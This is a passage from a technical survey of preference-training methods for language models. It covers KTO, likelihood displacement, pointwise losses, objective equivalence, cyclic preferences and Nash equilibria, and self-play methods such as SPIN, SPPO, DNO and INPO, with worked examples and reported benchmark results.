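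KTO applies this idea to r = log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ), the log-ratio from DPO. The reference point z₀ is the average log-ratio of the model's own answers, which is the KL divergence from the reference model. The value of an answer is

λ_D · σ( β(r − z₀) ) if it is good, and λ_U · σ( β(z₀ − r) ) if it is bad.

The loss is the average gap between this value and its maximum, λ_D or λ_U. The S-shaped function σ replaces Kahneman and Tversky's power function, which made training numerically unstable.

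The reference point, z₀, discourages the model from making a good answer more likely only through a change that also raises the log-ratios of its other answers. Such a change raises z₀ too, so the value doesn't improve. Computing z₀ exactly would mean sampling from the model throughout training. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead match each prompt with an answer to a different prompt in the same batch, average the log-ratios, and replace a negative average with zero. This estimate is biased but takes little compute.

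The weights λ_D and λ_U can correct for unequal numbers of good and bad answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good answers between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones, so with one good answer for every ten bad ones, λ_D would be 10 to 15 times λ_U. This is the opposite of loss aversion, the best-known finding of prospect theory, which supplied the shape of the loss. They suggest giving the bad answers more total weight only for tasks such as preventing toxic output.

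In one test on Llama 7B, KTO trained without 90% of the good answers still did at least as well as DPO trained on the full data. Another test kept only one answer per prompt from OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations, which removed 72% of the training data. The KTO model then beat the SFT target answers 63% of the time, against 60% for a DPO model trained on all the pairs. The margins of error are nearly 4 points, so this is better evidence that KTO can work without pairs than that it outperforms DPO. The answers also came from data sets collected for comparison, not from real users clicking a button. *MR-Align* (2025), which aims to make reasoning models more factual, cites KTO's tolerance of unequal labels as a strength.

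KTO sometimes makes the SFT stage unnecessary too. Llama models with 13 and 30 billion parameters did about as well with KTO alone as with SFT followed by KTO, whereas models that went straight to DPO rambled and invented conversations. But replacing the reference model with a uniform distribution lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 53.5 to 47.5.

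KTO's S-shaped function is nearly flat at both ends, so answers that are very easy or very hard for the model have almost no effect on training, as Ethayarajh and colleagues prove. They note that ignoring an answer labelled good with a very low log-ratio helps if the label is wrong, but the answer may instead be a hard example that the model needs to learn from. If the model underfits, they suggest a smaller β and more passes through the data.

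### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

As in the earlier DPO example, a pairwise loss can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The probability that both answers lose goes to other answers. Displacement is harmless if those are as good as the chosen answer, but Razin and colleagues call it catastrophic if they are much worse.

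Displacement, in which the preferred answer becomes less likely during training, can occur with a single prompt and one-word answers. In one experiment, each prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. Each model was given one pass of SFT on the preferred words and then trained with DPO on one prompt, and this was repeated for ten prompts. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as "yes" in lower case. Displacement also occurred with IPO, and in models that had no SFT beforehand.

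The cause is how a model turns its internal state into words. Each word has a vector, and the model scores the word by taking the dot product of that vector with the internal state, then converts the scores to probabilities. Training on a pair moves the state in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. Suppose "No" is chosen over "Never", and that "No" has the vector (1, 0), "Never" has (1, 1) and "Yes" has (−1, −1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, −1). A unit step in that direction lowers the score of "Never" by 1 and leaves that of "No" unchanged, so the gap widens as intended. But the score of "Yes" rises by 1, because the subtraction cancels the meaning that "No" and "Never" share and leaves a direction that has little to do with saying no.

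For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. The score is H_c · H_r − ‖H_c‖², where H_c and H_r are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected answers, respectively. Pairs with high scores contributed most to displacement.

Preference training can make a model less likely to refuse unsafe requests, even when the labels favour refusals, if the two answers in a pair are too alike. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs intended to make it refuse such requests. Its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to answers that complied. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores, whose answers were most alike, prevented the fall more effectively than adding an SFT term to the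 loss.

### Losses that hold the chosen answer up

Pointwise objectives address displacement by scoring each answer separately. Write r_c and r_r for the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers. Gorbatovski and colleagues compare several such losses, including these:

- Anchored preference optimisation (APO-Zero): −σ(βr_c) + σ(βr_r)
- Noise contrastive alignment (NCA): −log σ(βr_c) − ½ log σ(−βr_c) − ½ log σ(−βr_r)
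- Calibrated DPO (Cal-DPO): −log σ(r_c − r_r) + (r_c − 1/(2β))² + (r_r + 1/(2β))²

The table applies them to the earlier DPO example, with β = 1 and reference probabilities of 0.02 (chosen) and 0.04 (rejected). Both outcomes have the same gap in log-ratios.

| Loss | Chosen 0.03, rejected 0.02 | Chosen 0.01, rejected 0.0067 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| DPO + 0.1 × SFT loss | 0.64 | 0.75 |
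| APO-Zero | −0.27 | −0.19 |
| NCA | 1.17 | 1.38 |
| Cal-DPO | 0.33 | 3.38 |

All these methods except plain DPO favour the outcome in which the chosen answer gains probability. Cal-DPO does so most strongly because it sets a target for each log-ratio, much as IPO sets one for the gap. NCA also has a finite target for the chosen answer, because its two terms in r_c balance when βr_c = log 2. APO-Zero has no target, and its gradient shrinks as the log-ratios move away from zero. Apart from a constant, it equals KTO on paired data with z₀ = 0 and equal weights.

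A loss meant to make good answers more likely may not do so, because an update on one answer also changes the probabilities of others. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that too high a learning rate makes both good and bad answers less likely under KTO.

Results on mathematics are also mixed. An SFT term does not always protect mathematical ability, and a method can preserve it without one. Meng and colleagues suspect that preference training often hurts mathematical ability because of displacement, since the two answers in a pair may differ by a single digit. Their base Mistral model scored 28.1 on GSM8K after SFT, 21.8 after DPO and 22.2 after SimPO. ORPO and CPO, which include an SFT term, raised the score to 42.2 and 33.1, but RRHF, a ranking loss that also includes one, reduced it to 4.8. KTO, which has no SFT term, raised it to 38.5. On the instruction-tuned Mistral, ORPO lowered the score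 from 40.5 to 36.9.

### Which objectives are really different?

Some of the many proposed losses may be the same objective written differently. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) presents Opal, an algorithm for checking this. It treats two objectives as equivalent if they rank answers in the same order and lead to the same optimal decisions.

Opal describes each method by what it does to the gap between two answers' scores. A method may add a term to the gap, multiply it by a weight or apply a function to it, such as the logistic loss. Opal can reduce the method to a standard form under three conditions. Any added term must be a difference between two single-answer scores, so that the terms around a cycle of three answers sum to zero. The weight may depend on the prompt but not on the particular pair. The function must always rise or always fall. Two methods are equivalent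 if they have the same standard form. If a method fails a condition, Opal produces a counterexample.

Of 33 methods, 25 reduce to a total of 14 standard forms. Ten share DPO's form, including cDPO, rDPO and several methods derived from game theory. SimPO and ORPO share another form. SimPO scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, and ORPO uses log-odds, which rise with that average, so the two scores rank answers identically.

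KTO's loss cannot be written as a function of the gap alone, because the weight of a pair depends on where its answers lie relative to z₀. For example, the two outcomes in the table above have the same gap but different losses under APO-Zero, and therefore under KTO with z₀ = 0. Raheja and Pochhi nevertheless list KTO as a special case of the ΨPO objective behind IPO, though their theorem covers only DPO, IPO and SLiC.

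Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method, fails for a different reason. It rescales each answer's reward by the mean and spread of its batch, so the gap between two answers depends on the others in the batch. Rewards of 1.0 and 0.6 are 2.0 apart after rescaling if they are alone in the batch, but only about 0.9 apart if it also contains rewards of 0.3 and −0.2. Three of the eight methods that Gaikwad labels irreducible, including PPO, lie outside the framework rather than failing any of its conditions, because they don't compare whole answers in pairs.

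Gaikwad states that methods equivalent in this sense share an optimum, though they may approach it differently and end with different parameters. cDPO is a counterexample to the shared optimum, since its best gap on unanimous labels is finite and DPO's is infinite. ORPO's SFT term, which dominates its loss, is not a function of any gap, so the form ORPO shares with SimPO is of little use for predicting the resulting model. IPO's squared loss falls and then rises, so it fails the third condition if that is taken literally, yet Gaikwad counts IPO as reducible. The analysis also leaves out where the pairs come from, which is a large part of the difference between DPO and the self-play and online methods that share its form.

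## What should a model aim for when preferences go in circles?

The methods described so far rank answers from best to worst by giving each one a number, such as an implicit reward, an average log-probability or a win rate against some opponent. A group's preferences may have no such order, even if each member's preferences do. Several researchers therefore propose aiming instead for a model that no other model can beat more than half the time.

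### How pooled preferences form a cycle

Suppose a third of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, another third in the order B, C, A, and the rest in the order C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, a cycle known as the Condorcet paradox. No scores r can agree with all three majorities, because they would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A).

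*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if no pair is tied, scores that agree with every majority exist exactly when there is no cycle. It is enough to check for cycles of three. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. Then either C beats A, so A, B and C form a cycle, or A beats C, so A, C and D form one.

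A preference model can represent cycles because it reads both answers together. The simplest kind has to process every pair separately, which is slow when there are many candidates. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) instead describes a model that gives each answer a vector and computes the preference from the two vectors. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, add ordinary scores to this, so that the log-odds of y beating y′ are

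r(y) − r(y′) + a cyclic term.

In two dimensions, the cyclic term can be the sine of the angle from one answer's vector to the other's. Three answers whose vectors are 120° apart then form a cycle in which each answer beats the next with probability σ(0.87), or about 70%.

### How often do cycles occur?

Liu and colleagues estimate how common cycles should be in theory. For three answers, which can be ranked in six ways, they drew the share of people holding each ranking at random, and about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. They also prove that with three or more annotators, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. The proof assumes that annotators draw their rankings independently from a Luce model, which gives each answer a positive weight and builds a ranking by repeatedly picking the next answer with probability proportional to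 its weight.

The theorem is weaker evidence of lasting disagreement than it looks. Under a Luce model, the chance that a random annotator ranks answer y above answer y′ follows the Bradley–Terry formula, w/(w + w′), where w and w′ are the answers' weights. If the weights differ, the population has a clear order, and the cycles come from chance differences within a small panel. A cycle among many answers also may not include any of the good ones.

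Measurements of cyclic preferences are mostly indirect. Huang and colleagues report that their model with a cyclic term beat the alternatives by 1.23% with Gemma-2B on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models. Such a small gain could also come from the model's extra flexibility. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures such as accuracy, speed and answer length as voters choosing between language models, and finds at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a set of exam questions. This shows how easily conflicting criteria produce cycles, but the search covered every combination of three measures and involved no human voters. Language models also make cyclic choices, which *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains as a mixture of several consistent orderings.

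Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, cites reports of cycles in psychology experiments and e-sports results. Toyoda warns that failing to detect cycles is not evidence that there are none, and proposes a test that can provide such evidence. Toyoda's simulations of the test use 100 to 900 comparisons of every pair. Public preference data often have one label per compared pair and leave most pairs of answers uncompared, so they cannot be used to tell whether cycles are common or rare.

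### The preference game

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) define the aim through a game in which two players each choose a model, π and π′. The first player receives P(π ≻ π′), the average probability that an answer from π beats an answer from π′ to the same prompt, and the second receives 1 − P(π ≻ π′).

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own. The preference game is symmetric, since both players have the same options and rules, and their payoffs always sum to 1. Neither can therefore guarantee more than ½, and by the minimax theorem, each can guarantee exactly ½. A model π* that guarantees ½ wins at least 50% of the time against any opponent. Such a model is known as a minimax winner in social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision.

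For example, suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time. Let a, b and c be the probabilities with which the equilibrium model gives each answer. Against an opponent that always answers A, the model wins 0.5a + 0.1b + 0.7c of the time. Setting this equal to 0.5, and doing the same for opponents that always answer B or C, gives a = 1/3, b = 2/9 and c = 4/9.

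| Model | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 90% | 30% | 57% |
| Always B | 10% | 50% | 80% | 47% |
| Always C | 70% | 20% | 50% | 47% |
| Equilibrium | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Ranking the answers by average win rate puts A first, as does a Bradley–Terry fit when every pair is compared equally often. A model trained with RLHF without a KL penalty would then always answer A, and would lose 70% of the time to a model that always answers C.

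The ranking depends on the opponent. C does best against A, A against B, and B against C. The same is true when the opponent gives a mix of answers. If 60% of the sampling policy's answers are C and the rest are split evenly between A and B, B has the highest average win rate, and IPO favours B.

The equilibrium model gives C most often, although C loses to B 80% of the time. In a cycle of three, each answer's share is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. A beats B by the largest margin, so C, which beats A, has the largest share.

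A model with this protection wins less often than it could against some opponents. If an opponent always answers B, a model that always answers A would win 90% of the time, while the equilibrium model wins only 50%. A developer who knows the opponent can do better by training against it.

If one answer beats every other, the equilibrium model always gives that answer. Liu and colleagues give an example in which the winning answer is preferred to each of the other three only 51% to 53% of the time, and those three form a cycle. When no answer beats all the rest and there are no ties, the equilibrium includes at least three answers. Liu and colleagues present this as a way to preserve minority preferences, but if a 51% majority agrees on one answer, the model never gives the answers the other 49% prefer.

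Munos and colleagues also argue that the equilibrium is more stable. In their example, three groups of nearly equal size have preferences that form a cycle. Changing one group's share by two percentage points can switch unpenalised RLHF from always giving one answer to always giving another, while the equilibrium probabilities stay within about a point of one third. That stability depends on the cycle, because with only two answers the equilibrium also switches completely when the majority changes.

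### Finding the equilibrium by self-play

Training a model to beat its latest version does not work when preferences are cyclic, because the strategy that beats the latest version keeps changing. Training two models against each other can also be unstable, and both have to fit in memory.

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that one model is enough because the game is symmetric. Their method, self-play preference optimisation (SPO), uses a no-regret update. This is a rule under which the model does nearly as well, averaged over many rounds, as the best single strategy it could have followed throughout. One such rule is

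π_next(y) ∝ π(y) · e^(η · P(y ≻ π)),

where η is the step size. Each update makes answers that beat the current model more likely.

A model playing against itself always has a win rate of 50%, so the no-regret property means that no fixed strategy could have averaged much more than 50% against the models produced during training. The average of these models is a strategy that picks one of them at random for each answer. No strategy can win much more than 50% against it, so it is close to an equilibrium.

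The latest model in the sequence may not be close to the equilibrium. In the example above, start with equal probabilities and set η = 5. After three updates, the model gives A 57% of the time, B 7% and C 36%. After the fourth, C is the most likely, at 53%. The model keeps circling the equilibrium, so stopping at the last update gives an arbitrary point on the path. The average of the models still approaches the equilibrium, so the method has average-iterate convergence but not last-iterate convergence. To use the average, developers would have to store many versions of a large network or train another network to imitate the mixture.

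In practice, SPO samples several attempts from the current model, has a preference model compare every pair, and rewards each attempt by the share of comparisons it wins. Swamy and colleagues tested it on simulated control tasks, not language models. When they combined groups with conflicting preferences, SPO consistently found the minimax winner, while the approach based on a reward model always converged on a single behaviour.

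### The regularised game

Adding a KL penalty for each player makes last-iterate convergence easier. The first player's payoff becomes

P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

Munos and colleagues prove that this regularised game has exactly one equilibrium. It satisfies

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(P(y ≻ π*)/τ).

This is IPO's solution with the sampling policy μ replaced by the trained model itself. Game theorists call it a quantal response equilibrium, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes.

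The penalty moves the equilibrium away from that of the original game. The table shows the size of this shift in the three-answer example when the reference model gives each answer equally often.

| Penalty weight | A | B | C | Lowest win rate against any opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 36% | 32% | 33% | 44% |
| τ = 0.1 | 39% | 23% | 38% | 49% |
| No penalty | 33% | 22% | 44% | 50% |

At τ = 0.1 the most common answer is A instead of C, yet the guarantee is only about one percentage point weaker.

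Online IPO uses this connection by applying the IPO loss to pairs sampled from the current model, with fresh labels from a preference model. If training converges, the gap between any two answers matches its target, and the model is the regularised equilibrium. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) proves the link between online IPO and self-play. It also introduces IPO-MD, which samples the pairs from a mixture of the current model and the reference model.

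That mixture comes from Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues (MD stands for mirror descent, the family of updates to which the no-regret rule above belongs). At each step, Nash-MD forms an opponent

π_mix(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ)

and then updates the model to

π_next(y) ∝ π_mix(y) · e^(η · P(y ≻ π_mix)).

The pull towards the reference model damps the circling. With a suitably shrinking step size, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the model after T updates is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). The latest model therefore converges to the equilibrium, so training doesn't require storing earlier ones. With a weak penalty, the bound takes longer to fall. At τ = 0.1, bringing it down to 0.1 takes about 8,000 exact updates. The proof also assumes that each answer's probability can be adjusted separately, which a neural network doesn't allow.

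Munos and colleagues tried a neural version of Nash-MD on summarisation, with PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The best version gave the reference model a weight of 0.125 in the mixture. It beat every other model in the comparison, including plain self-play (59% of the time) and an RLHF baseline (60%). A model trained only to beat the SFT model won 94% of comparisons with that model but just 15% with the RLHF baseline. Plain self-play beat the SFT model 98% of the time, so the choice of opponent affected how well training worked as well as what it aimed for. Munos and colleagues say the experiment does not establish an advantage over RLHF, because they trained the two approaches with different models of human preference and did not fully tune the methods.

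Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, object that a regularised equilibrium may not reflect people's true preferences. Their method first solves the regularised game with the reference model as a "magnet" that attracts the trained model, then makes the solution the new magnet and solves the game again. Wang and colleagues prove that each solution is closer than the last to an equilibrium of the original game, and that the solutions converge to such an equilibrium. Within each round, the distance to the regularised equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor per step.

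As in RLHF, the reason to keep the original reference model is that a learned preference model can be wrong about unusual answers. Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, took SPPO, a self-play method, and added a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Their preference model had only 0.4 billion parameters. With the penalty, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.5% to 35.4% for Mistral-7B and from 38.8% to 43.7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, but only from 50.5% to 51.8% for Gemma-2B. The comparison favours the penalised versions because Tang and colleagues tuned the type and strength of the penalty. Still, the results suggest that reaching the exact equilibrium of an imperfect preference model can be worse than staying near the reference model. Approximations in training weaken the guarantee further, as Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026)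 point out for DNO, another self-play method, in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*.

### Does the equilibrium serve people who disagree?

The model that wins the most comparisons may not be the one that benefits people most, because a vote does not record how much the voter cares. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much benefit is lost. They assume that each user assigns every answer a utility between 0 and 1, and prefers y to y′ with probability σ(s · (u(y) − u(y′))). A larger s means that choices follow utilities more reliably. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any allowed model could achieve, divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. The best possible distortion is 1.

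Some distortion is unavoidable. Let s = 5, and suppose 9.2% of users give answer A a utility of 1 and every other answer 0. The remaining users give A a utility of 0 and every other answer 0.04. The first group chooses A almost every time, while the second chooses against it only slightly more often than not, so A wins about half its comparisons with each of the other answers. The other answers also tie among themselves. A's average utility is 0.092, about 2.5 times the 0.036 of any other answer, but if each user makes only one comparison, no amount of data can show that A is best.

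Gölz and colleagues prove that the equilibrium does as well as this limit allows. Its distortion is at most

(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)),

which is 2.53 for s = 5. The proof compares the equilibrium model with whichever allowed model has the highest average utility. The equilibrium model wins at least half of these comparisons. Straight-line bounds on the S-shaped function σ turn that win rate into a bound on utility, so at s = 5 the equilibrium model provides at least 39% of the best possible average. The result holds whichever pairs people compared and however tightly the KL limit binds.

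RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this analysis, have a worse guarantee than the equilibrium. Without a KL limit, their distortion is at least about s when s is large, and at most the square of the equilibrium's bound. With a KL limit, their distortion can grow exponentially in s.

In the exponential case, nearly all the comparisons involve a popular answer C that the reference model almost never gives. The KL limit rules C out, so the model has to choose between A, which most people like a little, and B, which only a tiny minority like. Both usually lose to C. The minority's votes raise B's win rate against C slightly above A's, so B gets the higher reward, although its average utility is far lower. This example requires comparison data very unlike the reference model's answers. Gölz and colleagues do not settle how bad RLHF can be when the compared answers come from the reference model.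 These are all worst-case results, so they do not show that the equilibrium is better for a typical population.

A good average can also hide poor results for particular groups. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, studied ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They simulated one comparison per person for training and used held-out ratings to measure utility in six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. They measured distortion in each group by comparing a method's average utility with that of the best fixed mixture of coffees for that group. The equilibrium's distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.28, worse than the 1.12 from serving the coffees at random. Training raised average utility in the whole population but lowered it in several groups.

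Brodkey and colleagues address this by letting the answer depend on who is asking. If half of users value only A and half value only B, no single mixture of answers can achieve an average utility above ½, but a model that knows each user's type can achieve 1. Their algorithm keeps a separate mixture for each group and combines those for the groups a user belongs to. Each comparison updates the mixture for every group that includes the person who made it. This reduced the worst-group distortion for coffee to 1.08. In a second study, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing different personas. The algorithm's worst-group distortion was 1.07, compared with 1.36 for the equilibrium and 1.74 for choosing at random.

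Both studies use a few fixed options rather than free-form text. The developer also has to choose the groups in advance and know who belongs to each. The benefit depends on how well group membership predicts people's preferences. If nearly everyone in a group shares a favourite answer that the KL limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1 as data accumulate. The worst-case bound is the same as for the ordinary equilibrium if membership is unrelated to preferences.

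## How do self-play methods train a model, and what have they achieved?

Self-play methods train a language model in rounds, on answers that the model wrote at the start of each round. Of four that appeared in 2024, SPPO, DNO and INPO approximate the equilibrium of a preference game, while SPIN trains a model to match example answers. In the formulas below, π_t is the model at the start of a round and π is the model in training.

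### SPIN: the example answer always wins

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) needs only the prompts and example answers that developers already use for SFT. In each round, the current model answers every prompt. SPIN then trains the model with the example as the chosen answer and the model's own answer as the rejected one, so no annotator has to choose between them.

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, present this as a game. One player learns a score f(y) that separates the examples from the model's answers. The other looks for a model whose answers get high scores, minus a KL penalty of weight λ for moving away from π_t. By the same algebra as in DPO, the solution implies that f(y) is λ log(π(y)/π_t(y)) plus a constant, so one network can play both parts. With y_e for the example and y_o for the model's own answer,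 the loss is

L = −log σ( λ log[ π(y_e)/π_t(y_e) ] − λ log[ π(y_o)/π_t(y_o) ] ).

This is DPO's loss with the previous round's model as the reference model.

SPIN training has no further effect once the model's answers have the same distribution as the examples. Chen, Deng and colleagues prove that the objective reaches its optimum only at that point. SFT has the same optimum, so in theory SPIN cannot make a model better than its examples. It also cannot learn when one of the model's own answers is better than the example.

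The experiments began with a 7-billion-parameter model already trained with SFT on UltraChat, a collection of dialogues. More SFT on the same data either failed to improve the model's scores or lowered them. SPIN, using 50,000 of the dialogues, raised its average on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six tests of knowledge and reasoning, from 58.14 to 63.16. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks answers to 80 multi-turn questions out of ten, its score rose from 5.94 to 6.78. These results were comparable to those of a DPO model trained on 62,000 additional preference pairs. The paper describes the examples as human data, but ChatGPT generated the UltraChat dialogues, so the model was learning from a stronger model.

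### SPPO: fitting each answer to its win rate

Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) turns the no-regret rule from the preference game into a regression. Taking logarithms of that rule gives

log( π_next(y)/π_t(y) ) = η · P(y ≻ π_t) − log Z,

where η is the step size and Z is the sum that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. DPO and IPO remove Z by subtracting one answer's equation from another's. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, replace log Z with η/2 and fit each answer separately:

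L = [ log( π(y)/π_t(y) ) − η · ( P̂(y ≻ π_t) − ½ ) ]².

P̂ is the answer's estimated win rate against the current model. An answer that wins more than half its comparisons has a positive target, so it should become more likely, and one that wins fewer than half should become less likely. SPPO is therefore a pointwise objective and, like Cal-DPO, counteracts likelihood displacement.

In each round, the model writes five answers to each of about 20,000 prompts. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, compares every pair of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's estimated win rate is the average over its comparisons. The developers keep the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt and minimise the loss on both. They run three rounds, each with new prompts.

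Wu and colleagues prove that the average of the models from T rounds approaches the equilibrium at a rate of 1/√T, provided every regression is solved exactly and η shrinks at the same rate. In their experiments, they ran three rounds, set η to 1,000, and kept the last model instead of the average.

The large η makes the shortcut for Z inaccurate. Suppose the model gives two answers equally often and the first always beats the second. If a tie between identical answers counts as half a win, the first answer wins 75% of the time against the model and the second wins 25%. With η = 1, the exact rule gives log-ratios of 0.22 and −0.28, close to the shortcut's 0.25 and −0.25. With η = 1,000, the exact rule raises the first answer's probability from ½ to almost 1, a log-ratio of 0.69. The shortcut sets a target of 250, which would require a probability above 1.

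Real answers start with far smaller probabilities and so have more room to rise. But their targets are so distant that the learning rate and the length of training largely determine how far the model moves. The loss then behaves much like ordinary reinforcement learning with the win rate as the reward, a connection Wu and colleagues also draw.

Estimating the win rate more carefully made little difference. A Mistral model reached a final length-controlled (LC) win rate of 28.5% when all five answers were used for the estimate, and 28.3% when only the best and worst were used.

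### DNO: large-margin pairs and a teacher

Direct Nash optimisation (DNO) starts from the same rule but fits the gap between two answers, which removes Z exactly. Let d* be the difference between the two answers' win rates against π_t, and let d be β times the difference between their log-ratios, again relative to π_t. The loss is

L = −σ(d*) · log σ(d) − σ(−d*) · log σ(−d).

It is lowest when d equals d*, which is what the no-regret rule requires if β is 1/η.

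Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, derive this loss but train with a simpler one. In each round, the current model writes several answers to a prompt, and a stronger teacher model supplies another. GPT-4 scores them all. The researchers then pair answers whose scores are far apart and apply the ordinary DPO loss, with π_t as the reference model. Wu and colleagues describe this practical version as essentially iterative DPO.

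DPO's loss is the special case in which σ(d*) equals 1. But d* is a difference between two win rates, each between 0 and 1, so d* is at most 1 and σ(d*) is at most about 0.73. Rosset and colleagues justify setting σ(d*) to 1 by rescaling the rewards and keeping only large-margin pairs. Tsai and colleagues object that a wide gap on a rating scale is not necessarily a wide gap in win rate.

Scoring answers against a rubric departs further from the theory. Self-play can handle cyclic preferences because an answer's win rate against π_t changes as π_t changes, whereas a rubric is meant to give an answer the same score whatever it competes with. The experiments with practical DNO are therefore evidence about fresh data and good annotation more than about the equilibrium.

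Rosset and colleagues also prove that each exact update produces a model that beats its predecessor at least half the time. But when preferences are cyclic, every update can meet this standard while the models circle the equilibrium without converging to it.

### INPO: IPO with a moving reference

Iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO) aims for the equilibrium of the regularised game, so it keeps the original reference model π_ref throughout. In *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024), each round begins by sampling pairs of answers from the current model. A preference model labels them, and training minimises

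L = ( h_t(y_c, y_r) − 1/(2η) )².

Here h_t is the gap that appears in IPO's loss, but measured against a mixture of the current and reference models proportional to π_t^(1−τ/η) · π_ref^(τ/η). As before, τ is the weight of the KL penalty. In INPO a larger η means a smaller step, the reverse of its effect in SPPO.

Like IPO, INPO can replace the unknown win rates with a simple label without changing the optimum, provided both answers come from π_t. This makes INPO easier to run than Nash-MD, which needs answers from a mixture of two models that developers can only approximate. When π stops changing between rounds, h_t is τ/η times the gap relative to π_ref, so the loss sets that gap to 1/(2τ). This is the same condition as in online IPO, whose solution is the regularised equilibrium.

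In practice, a few rounds of training on a finite sample may end far from that point. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that standard iterative methods can become exponentially less efficient at learning as the KL penalty weakens, because a model's own answers may cover too few of the possible answers.

### The original results

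The developers of SPPO, DNO and INPO all reported LC win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Base model | Annotator | Teacher's answers | LC win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | PairRM, 0.4B | None | 17.11% → 28.53% |
| SPPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | PairRM, 0.4B | None | 22.92% → 38.77% |
| DNO | Orca-2.5, 7B | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 7% → 33% |
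| INPO | Llama-3-8B after SFT | Open-weight preference model | None | 42.6% at the end |

These figures cannot show which method is best, because the experimental setups also differ in almost every other way. DNO started from a much weaker model than SPPO, but it used a far stronger annotator, a teacher and about ten times as many prompts, spread over six rounds. SPPO's results differ by ten points depending on which of two base models it starts from.

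Scores also depend on the judge. *S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists two scores for the final Llama model trained with SPPO, 38.77% with one GPT-4 judge configuration and 44.79% with another. That difference is larger than the gap between SPPO and INPO. Self-play isn't necessary for a high score, since Meng and colleagues reported 44.7% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct for SimPO, which doesn't use it.

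The SPPO paper's own comparisons are more informative because they hold the base model, prompts and annotator fixed. On Mistral, three rounds of SPPO reached 28.5%, against 22.3% for iterative DPO and 20.1% for iterative IPO. SPPO also preserved mathematical ability better. The base model scored 41.9 on GSM8K, and the final scores were 42.7 for SPPO, 37.5 for IPO and 32.3 for DPO.

However, Snorkel's publicly available model, trained with iterative DPO from the same base model and with the same annotator, reached 26.4%, four points above the paper's DPO baseline and only two below SPPO. Much of SPPO's lead may therefore come from how well each method was implemented. The order also changed when PairRM was the judge, with IPO beating SPPO in the third round. Wu and colleagues attribute this to PairRM's preference for long answers, since the IPO model's answers averaged 2,760 characters and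 the SPPO model's 2,163.

### An independent test of DNO

In November 2026, Tsai and colleagues published an independent re-implementation of practical DNO, based on experiments they ran in 2024. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 on the 63,967 prompts in UltraFeedback, a public preference data set, using a third of them in each of three rounds. GPT-4o supplied a teacher's answer to every prompt.

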